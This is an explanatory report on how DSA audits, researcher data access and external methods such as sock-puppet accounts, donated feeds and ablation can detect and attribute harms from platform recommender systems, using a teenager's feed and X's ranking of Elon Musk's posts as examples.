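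On paper, the auditor has very good access. Before the audit starts, the company must describe its internal controls (the checks it uses to make sure it complies) and explain its algorithmic systems. It must then give the auditor access to the necessary data, including personal data, and to testing environments, staff and premises.

The auditor has to reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. It first estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. A service may be prone to breaches because of what it does or who uses it, the company's controls may miss errors, and the auditor may miss them too. The greater these risks, the more thorough the audit has to be.

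The auditor must always test the company's internal controls and analyse the evidence on each obligation. It has to test the recommender system itself only if it has reasonable doubts about what the company has told it, or if it considers such tests necessary. The regulation's preamble states that audits of algorithmic systems should include tests, for instance in a simulated environment. Under the binding articles, however, an auditor who finds the paperwork convincing can approve a risk assessment without checking what the feed shows a simulated fifteen-year-old user.

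If the auditor works from a sample, it has to justify the sample's size and make sure it is representative. The auditor should take account of changes to the service during the year, personalisation, and groups such as minors. The choice of sample matters a lot for harms that affect few people. If one user in a thousand is a teenager having a bad week, a random sample of 2,000 feeds will contain about two of them, which is too few to show how the feed treats them, so the auditor would have to sample such users separately.

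For each obligation, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or explains why it could not reach one. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the DSA's obligations negative. If the company was in breach for only part of the year, the auditor has to state this in the report, which can help to date the breach. The company must send the report to the Commission and the national authority without undue delay, as the European Commission explains, and publish it within three months.

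None of these steps requires the auditor to find out why a harmful effect exists. For Article 34, the auditor examines how the company identified its risks, what sources it used and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. For Article 35, the auditor examines whether the company's measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective. A company whose staff deliberately exploited low moods and one whose model learned to do so could receive the same negative conclusion. False information from the company counts as a "misstatement" whether or not it was intentional.

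The auditor's files may still contain what an investigator needs. The auditor has to compare how the company dealt with a risk before and after it introduced a measure, which can help to show causation. The auditor must also evaluate how senior management took part in decisions about risk, which is relevant to what the company knew. Article 67 allows the Commission to request information from audit firms as well as platforms, so it can ask for more than the published opinion.

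### What the published audits concluded

Auditors have reported on recommender systems and risk assessment in three rounds. The first covered 19 services in 2024, and the second covered 23 in late 2025. KPMG, which is itself one of the main DSA auditors, counted the results of the second round:

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the main ranking parameters (Article 27(1)) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
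| Offer a feed without profiling (Article 38) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Avoid manipulative interfaces (Article 25(1)) | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how recommender systems and other factors affect those risks (Article 34(2)) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

The results for recommender systems were better than a year earlier, when between 13 and 25 per cent of the conclusions on those obligations were negative. However, Articles 27 and 38 cover only disclosure and choice, so a company can comply with both by describing its ranking accurately and offering an alternative, even if the ranking keeps unhappy teenagers watching sad videos. Auditors also noted that many companies still said too little about how they weight the parameters, which is a large omission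 because the ranking depends heavily on those weights.

Audit results were worse for risk assessment. The percentages correspond to about seven positive conclusions on Article 34(1), ten with comments, one negative and four audits without a conclusion. Two conclusions on Article 35(1) were negative. In most of the comments, auditors asked for better documentation, for example of how a company assesses new products. The one negative conclusion on manipulative interfaces concerned infinite scrolling and time-limited offers, so an auditor can object to a particular design feature under the existing rules.

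Nineteen of the 23 overall opinions were negative, although only 6 per cent of the conclusions on individual obligations were. This is mostly because one negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative. X's auditor, however, reached no negative conclusion on any obligation but still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations. This is hard to reconcile with the delegated regulation.

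Companies were still publishing the 2026 round on 1 December, so complete totals were not yet possible. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now compare their child protection with the guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. The site had refused throughout to verify ages, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy, but FTI rejected the argument. Scott and Jahangir caution that the documents measure companies against the risks named in the DSA and do not establish whether users are safe.

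### Whether the auditors are independent enough

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) gives the most detailed criticism. It reviews all 19 reports from the first round, 17 of them by EY, Deloitte and KPMG. Albert found that auditors mostly checked procedures, such as whether a company had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a measure. In at least three audits, the auditors recommended a clearer policy on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say whether any feature launched that year should have had one. In effect, the companies largely set the standards by which auditors judged them.

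The delegated regulation is partly responsible for this, because it requires auditors to derive their criteria from the company's own benchmarks. An auditor who thinks the benchmarks are too weak can say so, but the conclusion is then "positive with comments". Suppose a platform's benchmark for protecting teenagers is the share of self-harm videos it removes within a day. The platform could easily meet it while still filling teenagers' feeds with sad but legal videos. Articles 34 and 35 were also new, and auditors had no settled benchmarks to use instead. KPMG thinks companies and auditors need more guidance.

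Auditors have also declined to reach conclusions on obligations that the Commission is already investigating. Their industry group, the European Contact Group, recommends this in many cases. In the first round of audits, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 for this reason. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that fear of liability plays a part and cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the practice has a sound legal basis. The group's argument is weak, since an auditor needs only reasonable assurance and can state what evidence it had. The practice also means that there is no audit conclusion in the cases where a regulator already suspects serious harm.

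FTI, which is not bound by that guidance, reached conclusions when it audited X in the first round. It was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on risk management, partly because X had not properly assessed how its recommender system affected the risks. FTI also objected that X had treated its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, which leaves borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, as a protection without considering that it might create risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, saying that the law was uncertain and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO, a member of the industry group, and BDO withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating.

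Changing auditors is lawful, and other EU rules require it periodically to protect independence. But X's case shows that audit results can improve without the platform improving. Between the two rounds, the share of negative conclusions across all services fell from 11 to 6 per cent. KPMG sees this as steady improvement, and some of it probably is, but X's negative conclusions on risk disappeared because its new auditor withheld conclusions. When Albert was writing in December 2025, the Commission had not yet formally addressed whether auditors may do this.

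### Building an audit around one scenario

Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, foresaw some of these problems before the first audits began. They warned of "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to make their practices look legitimate, and proposed a method that starts from a specific harm to specific people. The method's four steps would work as follows for the teenager's feed.

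The auditor first learns how the platform operates and decides whom to involve, possibly developers, lawyers, researchers and young users. It also has to choose which product to audit. YouTube, for instance, has at least six features that recommend videos, each with its own team and objectives, so it makes little sense to audit them as a single algorithm.

Next, the auditor turns an abstract risk into a testable scenario. Meßmer and Degeling's example is a young adult in a personal crisis whose timeline contains too much content about self-harm. For the teenager, the scenario might be that the main feed shows fifteen-year-olds a growing share of videos about loneliness in the week after they finish several in one evening, and that this prolongs their low mood. The scenario specifies the people affected, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider consequence. Most risks will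 lead to many scenarios, so the auditor has to choose among them.

In the third step, measurement, the auditor considers several methods, from inspecting code to surveying users, and picks those that best test the scenario. Finally, the auditor evaluates the results in a reproducible report that recommends ways to reduce the harm.

The main advantage of this method is that a company can fail the test however good its paperwork is, because the prediction about the teenager's feed is either right or wrong. The auditor can also repeat the test after the company changes its system, or run it on a competitor. The delegated regulation does not prevent an Article 37 auditor from working this way, since the auditor has to choose its own methods. The main drawback is limited coverage. An auditor who tests five scenarios well may miss a sixth that matters more, and the company will probably dispute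 the choice of scenarios.

A scenario audit still establishes an effect, not its cause. In *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025) sort audit studies by purpose: to uncover unknown risks, to work out which parameters drive an algorithm's behaviour, to examine the interface, or to measure how much the algorithm contributes to a risk. An auditor could combine the teenager's scenario with a study of what drives the ranking to learn whether viewing time is responsible. Panigutti and colleagues also note that researchers developed most existing methods for use from outside a company, so auditors with internal access have few examples to follow. An investigator needs documents and witnesses to show what the company knew, because none of the four kinds of study is designed to do so.

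### Access for researchers

Researchers can apply for a platform's non-public data under Article 40(4). Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. A Digital Services Coordinator checks that the researchers belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The coordinator then sends the company a reasoned request. The company can ask the coordinator to change the request if it does not have the data, or if releasing the data would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

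This route opened only on 29 October 2025, when a delegated act with the detailed procedures came into force. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) reports that the Commission intends it to give researchers unprecedented power to scrutinise platforms, and has launched an online portal through which they can deal with companies and coordinators. The second round of audits contained no negative conclusions on Article 40, but this is poor evidence that the system works, because the audits covered a period before the route opened. According to KPMG, companies had written procedures but received no requests. For about half of the services, auditors marked the relevant obligations as not applicable. The audits for 2025–2026 are the first that can examine how companies respond to real applications.

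Under Article 40(12), researchers can also obtain data that are public on the platform, such as posts and view counts, without going through a coordinator. This right is older, but researchers have had trouble using it. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made the process too burdensome, and that December it fined X partly for obstructing researchers. In the second audit round, auditors reached no conclusion on this obligation for 24 per cent of services. Public data would in any case reveal little about the teenager, since they show which videos exist and how popular they are, but not which ones the feed chose for her.

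Researchers could learn much more from non-public data. The delegated act's preamble mentions individual users' viewing histories and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a feature to different groups of users and compares what happens. A researcher could request the results for users under 18 from every A/B test that changed the weight on viewing time. If the share of sad videos fell whenever the company lowered the weight, that would be strong evidence of both the effect and its cause.

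From the date of such a test, researchers could also tell when the company first had the result, but not who read it or what they decided. The emails that would show this usually come out only through the Commission's powers, leaks or lawsuits, and researchers cannot demand them. But researchers must publish their findings free of charge, and once a study of the teenager's feed has appeared, the company can hardly claim that it could not have known.

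## Measuring the harmful influence from outside

Researchers can learn a lot about a feed without the company's help by running test accounts, collecting what real users see, or paying users to change their settings and then surveying them. In the teenager's case, they would have to show that the feed gives unhappy fifteen-year-olds more sad videos than they would otherwise see. They would also have to show that the ranking causes this, rather than the teenagers' own searches or an oversupply of sad videos on the platform. Test accounts cannot show whether the videos then make anyone feel worse.

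The size of the effect, like the harm, depends on what the feed is compared with. If 30 per cent of the posts in a girl's feed are sad, that might be twice the share in a chronological feed and half the share she would pick herself.

| Method | What it controls for | Usual baseline | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial accounts | The user's behaviour, which the auditor scripts | An identical account that behaves differently in one respect | How real people behave, or whether the feed harms them |
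| Donated feeds | Who the user is, if each person supplies two versions of the feed | A chronological feed, or the posts the person wants to see | Lasting effects, or the feeds of people who do not donate |
| Experiments on real users | Differences between people, which random assignment evens out on average | Similar users with another feed setting | Which part of the ranking is responsible |
| Public engagement figures over time | Events that affect all accounts alike | The same account earlier, and other accounts | Whether the ranking, the audience or the news changed |

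### Four hundred artificial fifteen-year-olds

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers create accounts, script their behaviour and record what the platform shows them. This method suits the teenager's case because no real child has to watch anything.

Suppose an auditor registers 400 accounts as fifteen-year-olds and runs them from the same city at the same hours. A random half linger on sad videos. The other half, the controls, linger just as long on videos picked at random. Before starting, the auditor decides to call a feed "dominated" if more than half of its last hundred videos are sad. After a week, 24 of the 200 accounts in the sad-video group and 8 of the 200 controls have dominated feeds.

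difference = 24/200 − 8/200 = 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08

standard error = √(0.12 × 0.88/200 + 0.04 × 0.96/200) ≈ 0.027

95% interval = 0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.027 ≈ 0.03 to 0.13

The difference is 8 percentage points, and the data are consistent with a true difference of about 3 to 13 points. With 50 accounts in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −3 to 19, and the auditor could not rule out chance. The calculation also assumes that the accounts are independent. If the platform recognises that they all run on one server and treats them as a batch, 400 accounts may provide little more information than a handful.

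The auditor chose at random which accounts would linger on sad videos, so the platform's response to the lingering is the only good explanation for a gap this large. This is a causal finding about the system as a whole. The company will probably answer that this is ordinary personalization, which the auditor can check by adding 200 accounts that linger on football videos. If about 24 of those end up with feeds that show almost nothing but football, the system is not treating sad videos differently. The sad feeds could still do harm, but the auditor should then expect to find a general mechanism behind them rather than one specific to sadness.

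The 400 accounts would record the same videos whether staff had written a rule that produced the 8-point gap, managers had seen the gap in a test last spring and left it alone, or the model had picked up the pattern unnoticed. Running 40,000 accounts would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't help establish which of the three findings is correct.

### Why audits of the same platform disagree

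Sock-puppet audits often disagree with each other. Some researchers have concluded that YouTube steers viewers towards popular, mainstream videos, and others that it steers them towards fringe ones. *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) tested how much of this disagreement comes from the audits themselves.

The researchers trained accounts on 32 videos, either fringe or mainstream, then opened one starting video and followed the recommendations ten steps down. They kept the accounts synchronized to within a few seconds because YouTube's stock of videos changes constantly. They also compared identical accounts. Even those received somewhat different recommendations, so only a difference larger than this noise counted as an effect.

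The starting video affected the popularity of the recommended videos more than the training did. Switching it from fringe to mainstream raised their average popularity by about 1.5 to 2.9 million views, while switching all 32 training videos changed it by about 0.8 to 1.8 million. Average views also fell from 13.7 million at the first recommendation step to 6 million at the tenth. An audit that reports only the tenth step will therefore make the platform appear to favour more obscure videos than an audit that stops at the first.

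In the teenager's scenario, an account may get sad recommendations just because its last video was sad. All 400 accounts should therefore finish on the same neutral video before the auditor starts counting.

Some choices seemed not to matter. Accounts that watched a tenth of each video received much the same recommendations as those that watched half or all of it, and browsers with YouTube's cookies worked as well as logged-in accounts. With only a few runs per setting, these results are weak evidence that the choices make no difference. They are also specific to YouTube. On an app with fifteen-second clips, a few seconds of hesitation may be the strongest signal of a user's interest.

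More fundamentally, scripts do not behave like people. Chandio and colleagues cite a simulation in which a user who blindly followed the next suggested video saw more and more niche content, while a user who chose videos by preference did not. A script that blindly follows suggestions can therefore find a rabbit hole that few people would go down.

Newer audits try to make the accounts respond to the content of each video. *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), from the Slovak research institute KInIT, describes TikTok accounts that transcribe each video's soundtrack and pass the text to a language model, which classifies its topic and, where relevant, its stance. If these match the account's assigned interest, the account watches to the end, likes the video and bookmarks it. If not, it skips within a second or two. On 350 hand-labelled videos, the model identified the topic correctly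 at least 95 per cent of the time. The classification must be fast, because an account that stays on a video for several seconds has already signalled interest.

These accounts are more selective than a blind script, but they still differ from the teenager, who likes and bookmarks nothing and sometimes watches a cooking video. Their signals are stronger and more consistent than hers, so they will probably reach a one-sided feed sooner. The result is therefore better evidence of what the system can do than of how often users end up with such a feed.

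This affects comparisons between artificial users less, because both sides are artificial in the same way. Another of the institute's audits compared accounts posing as minors with accounts posing as adults that had the same interests. As EU law requires, TikTok did not appear to tailor labelled advertisements to the minors. But undisclosed promotional videos matched the minors' interests closely, more so than labelled advertisements matched the adults'. The audit did not show whether anyone at TikTok had planned this.

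### Feeds that users donate

Donated data come from real people, so they avoid the problem of scripts that do not behave like real users. In the EU, users can ask a platform for their own viewing history and give it to researchers. But a history alone does not show why someone's viewing changed. If sad videos went from 5 to 40 per cent of the teenager's viewing in March, the feed may have pushed them or she may have looked for them.

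Collecting two feeds from the same person at the same moment helps outside researchers measure a platform's harmful influence. Smitha Milli and colleagues did this for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their personalized feed. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

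Both feeds belonged to the same person, so differences in personality or politics could not explain the gaps between them. Sixty-two per cent of the political tweets in the personalized feed expressed anger, against 52 per cent in the chronological one. Tweets from the personalized feed were also 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to the other political side, and they left readers feeling slightly worse about that side.

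In the study by Milli and colleagues, the lower rating for the algorithm's political tweets was 0.18 standard deviations, although users rated the personalized feed as a whole slightly higher (by 0.06). The researchers also asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, because a company could object that people like angry tweets but have no way to ask for them. They built a third feed from the answers. This feed, based on stated preferences, is the most useful baseline for an audit of manipulation because it comes closest to the user's own judgment. It was also the crudest in this study, since the researchers could only reorder about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already chosen.

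In these data, the chronological feed clearly favored frequent posters. Tweets from the news agency Reuters appeared 532 times in the participants' chronological feeds and only 14 times in the personalized ones. One could interpret this as the ranking suppressing news or as it preventing a busy newsroom from filling the feed.

The study captured a single moment for each person, so it cannot show whether anyone's views changed permanently. Its participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally. An audit of teenagers would have an even less representative sample, because parents have to consent, and families with a child in trouble may be less likely to agree. Browser extensions also miss what people watch in phone apps, which is probably most of what a fifteen-year-old watches.

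### Experiments on real users

Randomly assigning users to different feeds can reveal how a feed affects people as well as what it shows them. The platform is in the best position to run such an experiment, and Twitter did so when it introduced personalized ranking in 2016, leaving a random 1 per cent of users on the chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at Twitter, compared that group with a sample of 4 per cent of the remaining users. The chronological group included nearly two million daily active accounts.

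They measured how far tweets by 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries travelled in each group between April and August 2020:

amplification = (share of the personalized group reached ÷ share of the chronological group reached − 1) × 100%

A tweet counted as reaching a user if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. The measure is zero if ranking made no difference and 100 per cent if it doubled the audience. In Canada it was 43 per cent for the Liberals and 167 per cent for the Conservatives; in Britain it was 112 per cent for Labour and 176 per cent for the Conservatives. The main right-wing party had the advantage in all of the seven countries except Germany. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones.

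The result depends on what one counts. When the team calculated amplification for each politician separately, party made no significant difference. Both results can be true, because politicians share audiences. When ranking brings two politicians from the same party a hundred extra readers each, the party gains two hundred readers if these are all different people, but only one hundred if both politicians reach the same people. An auditor of the teenager's feed must similarly choose between counting how many teenagers see any sad videos and counting how many each of them sees, and should choose before looking at the data.

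Huszár and colleagues list two weaknesses. Users in the chronological group still saw posts that users with ranked feeds had shared, so the experiment probably understates the effect. Twitter had also used the comparison to improve its ranking, so the ranking being tested kept changing.

The researchers could not explain why the right gained more. They suggested that parties might use Twitter differently and left the mechanism to further research. So even a company with full access to its own system can run a huge experiment and find an effect without learning what causes it. If one regards the imbalance as harmful, it could not count as emergent after October 2021, because Twitter had published the finding and therefore knew about it.

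Outsiders can run smaller experiments by paying people to change their settings. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) recruited American users of X in the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, and randomly assigned them to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the experiment.

Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Party allegiance and hostility between the parties did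 not change. Among people who already used the algorithmic feed, turning it off changed none of these attitudes.

The likely reason is that the algorithm had changed whom people followed. Users who switched to it began following more conservative activists, whose posts also appear in the chronological feed. After the experiment, these users' chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Another possible reason is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from other users in ways the researchers did not measure.

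Gauthier and colleagues show that an algorithm's effect can persist after it is turned off, which changes how an auditor should read a null result. Platforms like to cite experiments in which researchers turned the algorithm off and nothing changed, but those experiments don't rule out a lasting effect. The chronological feed can also be a misleading baseline. After a month of sad videos, the teenager may follow a dozen accounts about loneliness, so her chronological feed would be sad too and the ranking would look harmless by comparison. New accounts, or her feed from before the bad week, would be a better baseline.

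The experiment can't show why X's feed leaned to the right. Twitter's own data showed a similar lean in 2020, two years before Elon Musk bought the company. The lean could have had one cause throughout or different causes before and after the sale. The experiment also compared whole feeds, which differ in dozens of ways, so it does not isolate the effect of any one ranking weight or rule.

The experiment also provides little evidence about distress. The researchers found no significant effect on wellbeing, but their participants were about fifty years old on average, and X is a political platform. It would be unethical to randomly assign lonely fifteen-year-olds to see more videos about loneliness, but researchers could ethically test the effect of showing fewer. Gauthier and colleagues mention another team that used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in X's feed,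 which changed how users felt about the other party. A similar tool could move sad videos down for half of a group of volunteers and leave the others' feeds alone. If the first half then felt better than the others, that would be good evidence that the order of the videos had been harming them.

### When the feed changes during the study

For three months around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook users to a chronological feed. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 per cent lower in the ordinary algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Many readers took this as evidence that Facebook's algorithm protected people from misinformation.

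But *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the ordinary feed was unusual in this period, because Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking, designed to make unreliable news less visible after the vote. The paper also reports that, in a separate set of Facebook data, untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent from early November and recovered the following March.

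By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could account for almost half of the gap between the two feeds. If the level of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, the level in the algorithmic feed was 59. If the emergency changes had cut that level by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76), and the gap would have been 22 per cent instead of 41. The true correction is probably smaller, because the experiment began in September and the drop in November. The two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the drop. Bagchi and colleagues claim only that the changes may account for a considerable part of the result.

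Random assignment worked, and the experiment correctly compared a chronological feed with the feed Facebook was running that autumn. The mistake was to treat that feed as the one people get in a normal month. The academics had registered their plan in advance, but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. The timing and effect of most of the 63 changes are still not public. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later criticism of the collaboration, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

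An auditor can reduce this risk by running the test and control groups at the same time, keeping a few unchanging accounts active for months before and after the test, and repeating the test later in the year. A regulator with DSA powers can ask for the list of changes. A service may also behave differently when someone is measuring it.

The emergency changes are evidence that Meta could reduce a particular kind of content within weeks once it decided to, which means it could also have tolerated that content's effect.

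### A sudden rise in Elon Musk's reach

Outside researchers sometimes have only public data. Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president on 13 July 2024, after an attempt to assassinate Trump. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared public data on Musk's posts on X with the same data for other prominent political accounts, before and after that date.

| Rise after mid-July 2024 | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's rise relative to theirs |
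|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% | 2.38 ÷ 1.57 = 1.52 |
| Retweets | 238% | 152% | 3.38 ÷ 2.52 = 1.34 |
| Likes | 186% | 130% | 2.86 ÷ 2.30 = 1.24 |

The researchers used the data to find when the change began, rather than assuming it began at the endorsement. According to *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024), they added up each observation's deviation from the average and looked for the point where the running total turned, which fell at the endorsement. They then used a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in the other accounts from the change in Musk's. This removes anything that lifted all accounts equally, such as general excitement about the election.

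It does not remove the effects of things that affected Musk alone, and there were many. He had just become the most prominent backer of a candidate who had nearly been killed, and he went on to give more than $100 million to the campaign. People had new reasons to read and share his posts, and a ranking model that predicts engagement would then show them more widely. An engineer who multiplied his scores by hand could produce the same break on the same day. So could a change that X made for an unrelated reason, if it happened to favour posts like his.

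The table contains weak evidence that X boosted Musk's posts. Compared with the other accounts, his views rose by about half but his likes by only a quarter, as one would expect if X had started showing his posts to people who were less keen on them. But news coverage would also have brought curious and hostile readers to his posts, which could produce the same pattern.

The results for parties are even less striking. Five Republican-leaning accounts gained more views after mid-July than five Democratic-leaning ones, but the two groups did not differ significantly in retweets. X had also restricted researchers' access to data, so some posts may be missing. Graham and Andrejevic accept that nobody can know from outside whether X changed its system to favour its owner. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher whom Iyer quotes, also thinks it is hard to tell whether this was intentional or a quirk of the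 algorithm.

A break in a time series can show when a change occurred, so an investigator knows which week's records to request. The break is poor evidence of intent unless something else connects its date to a decision.

An earlier episode had more of that connection. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had deployed code to increase the reach of Musk's tweets. About 80 engineers reportedly worked on it after his tweet about the Super Bowl did worse than one by President Biden. Musk called the reporting false, but he also posted a picture that Graham and Andrejevic read as confirming it.

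Milli and colleagues were collecting feeds that month. Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in their participants' personalized feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones, a difference of 1,236. The next most amplified account had a difference of 144. They had not planned this analysis, and a general formula can produce outliers, but an outlier this large is what one would expect from a special rule for one account. The counts make the reported boost more believable, but the evidence that somebody wanted it comes from the report about the engineers. No comparable report has emerged for July 2024, and settling the matter would require finding out what X changed in its ranking code that week and who asked for it.

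## Separating hand-set rules from learned behaviour inside the system

An auditor with access to a platform's code, settings and logs can investigate questions that outsiders cannot settle, such as whether somebody at X changed the ranking of Elon Musk's posts in July 2024. The auditor can start by listing the stages a post passes through before reaching a user. The auditor then reads the rules and weights at each stage, checks who changed them and when, and reruns past rankings with one component removed or altered (ablation). If the harmful pattern disappears, that component was at least part of the cause.

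### Reading the code

X's published description of its "For You" feed suggests what the list of stages might look like. Several of these stages mix human choices with learned patterns.

| Stage | What people decide | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | Which sources to search | Which posts resemble the user's history |
| First filters | How old a post may be, and whether to repeat posts the user has seen | Nothing |
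| Prediction | Which actions to predict | How likely this user is to take each one |
| Scoring | The weight of each action | Nothing |
| Adjustments | How far to lower repeated authors, and how to treat accounts the user does not follow | Nothing |
| Final filters | Which kinds of content to remove, such as spam and gore | How to recognise them |

According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), reading code is a good way to learn what a system is meant to do and what objective its learned parts optimise, but it reveals little about what the system does to users. A large platform also has so much code that individual engineers rarely understand all of it, so the institute recommends using interviews and company documents as well.

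Twitter's release of part of its code at the end of March 2023 illustrates both points. Readers soon found a hand-set rule in the code that favoured paying subscribers. According to CSMaP, the New York University centre that published Messing's analysis of the code, the rule could double the score of a subscriber's tweet among people who did not follow the author and quadruple it among those who did.

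They also found labels that marked a tweet's author as a Democrat, a Republican or Musk ("author_is_elon"). The last label attracted attention because of the February report that engineers had boosted Musk's posts. Comments in the code described the labels as purely for collecting metrics, and Musk said he had not known about them, as Fortune (2023) reported. Twitter then deleted the code that counted how often users saw tweets from each group.

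The company's explanation is plausible. A label changes nothing unless another part of the program uses it to alter a score, and an auditor with the full code can search for every place where that happens. Outsiders could not run that search because Twitter had published only part of the code. The release also came about six weeks after the reported boost, so even a complete copy would not have shown which code was running in February.

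However, a metric can affect the ranking indirectly. Suppose staff check Musk's reach whenever they test a new version of the feed, and drop the versions that reduce it. After a year the ranking will probably favour him, although nobody wrote code to make it do so. An auditor would find the evidence in the records of which versions staff launched and why.

### Rerunning a ranking with different weights

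A small example shows how ablation works. Suppose a platform scores posts on just two predicted actions, likes and comments:

score = (like weight × P(like)) + (comment weight × P(comment))

The platform's model predicts that divisive posts will get fewer likes than ordinary ones but four times as many comments. The company has set the like weight at 1 and the comment weight at 15. The auditor recalculates the scores from the saved predictions with both weights at 1.

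| | Divisive post | Ordinary post |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted like rate | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Predicted comment rate | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Score with weights of 1 and 15 | 0.05 + 1.20 = 1.25 | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Score with both weights at 1 | 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 |
| Score with both weights at 1, if a rule also tripled divisive posts | 0.13 × 3 = 0.39 | 0.12 |

Under the company's weights, the divisive post scores about three times as high as the ordinary one. With equal weights the gap almost vanishes, so it came from the weight the company chose for comments. The last row shows the effect if staff had also written a rule to triple the scores of divisive posts. That boost would have remained with equal weights, so the auditor would have known to look for the rule.

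The ranking depends on the model's predictions as well as the weight. If the model had predicted a comment rate of 0.02 for both posts, the divisive one would have scored 0.35 and ranked below the other, even with a comment weight of 15. A company would therefore be partly right to argue that its users caused the effect by commenting on divisive posts, but the company decided how much the comments would count.

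The divisive post still scores 0.01 higher than the ordinary one when both weights are 1, and it would score lower only if the comment weight fell below about 0.83. A feed shows posts in order of score, so a tiny lead can matter as much as a huge one. But real posts vary around these averages, and with such a small gap, many ordinary posts would outrank many divisive ones. The auditor should therefore compare average scores and also rerun thousands of real feeds to count how many divisive posts reach the top ten.

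This procedure finds a cause, but it cannot show why staff chose 15. They may have wanted to provoke arguments, or they may have thought comments were a sign of friends talking to each other, and either motive would have led them to the same number. The same uncertainty arises with Facebook's 2018 change to its ranking weights, where the evidence of motive is in internal documents.

### Who changed what, and when

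A good change log records the old and new values, the date, the names of the people who proposed and approved the change, and any test results they had at the time. The auditor can use the dates to compare changes in the settings with changes in users' feeds, and the names to identify people to interview.

X's recent code releases provide a public version of the first part of such a log. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, tracks the weight on the prediction that a user will mark a post "not interested":

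| Date in 2026 | Weight |
|---|---|
| August | −43.2 |
| Late September | −47.52 |
| Mid-October | −52.272 |
| Early November | −53.07 |
| December | −55.72 |

The first two steps are increases of exactly 10 per cent, and the last is an increase of 5 per cent. Such round steps suggest that somebody chose them by hand, since an automatic search for the best value would be unlikely to produce them. The public files do not show who chose them or what they hoped to achieve.

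Weights can change a lot in a few months. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported in August that copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as liking it. The ratio was about 28 in Mick's December figures.

The code may also contain rules that are not in use. In November X added labels for posts that fish for replies but left the feature switched off. The December release contains most of what the system needs to stop counting predicted replies to such posts, but Mick could not confirm that it does so, because one switch is not public. Mick also lists a switched-off rule that would cut the scores of certain posts by 70 per cent if they drew unusually many reposts or link clicks. X calls this "negativity". An auditor who finds an unused safeguard should ask why it is off. It may still be in testing, or managers may have rejected it because it reduced engagement.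 Rejection for that reason would be useful evidence that the company could have reduced a harm and chose not to.

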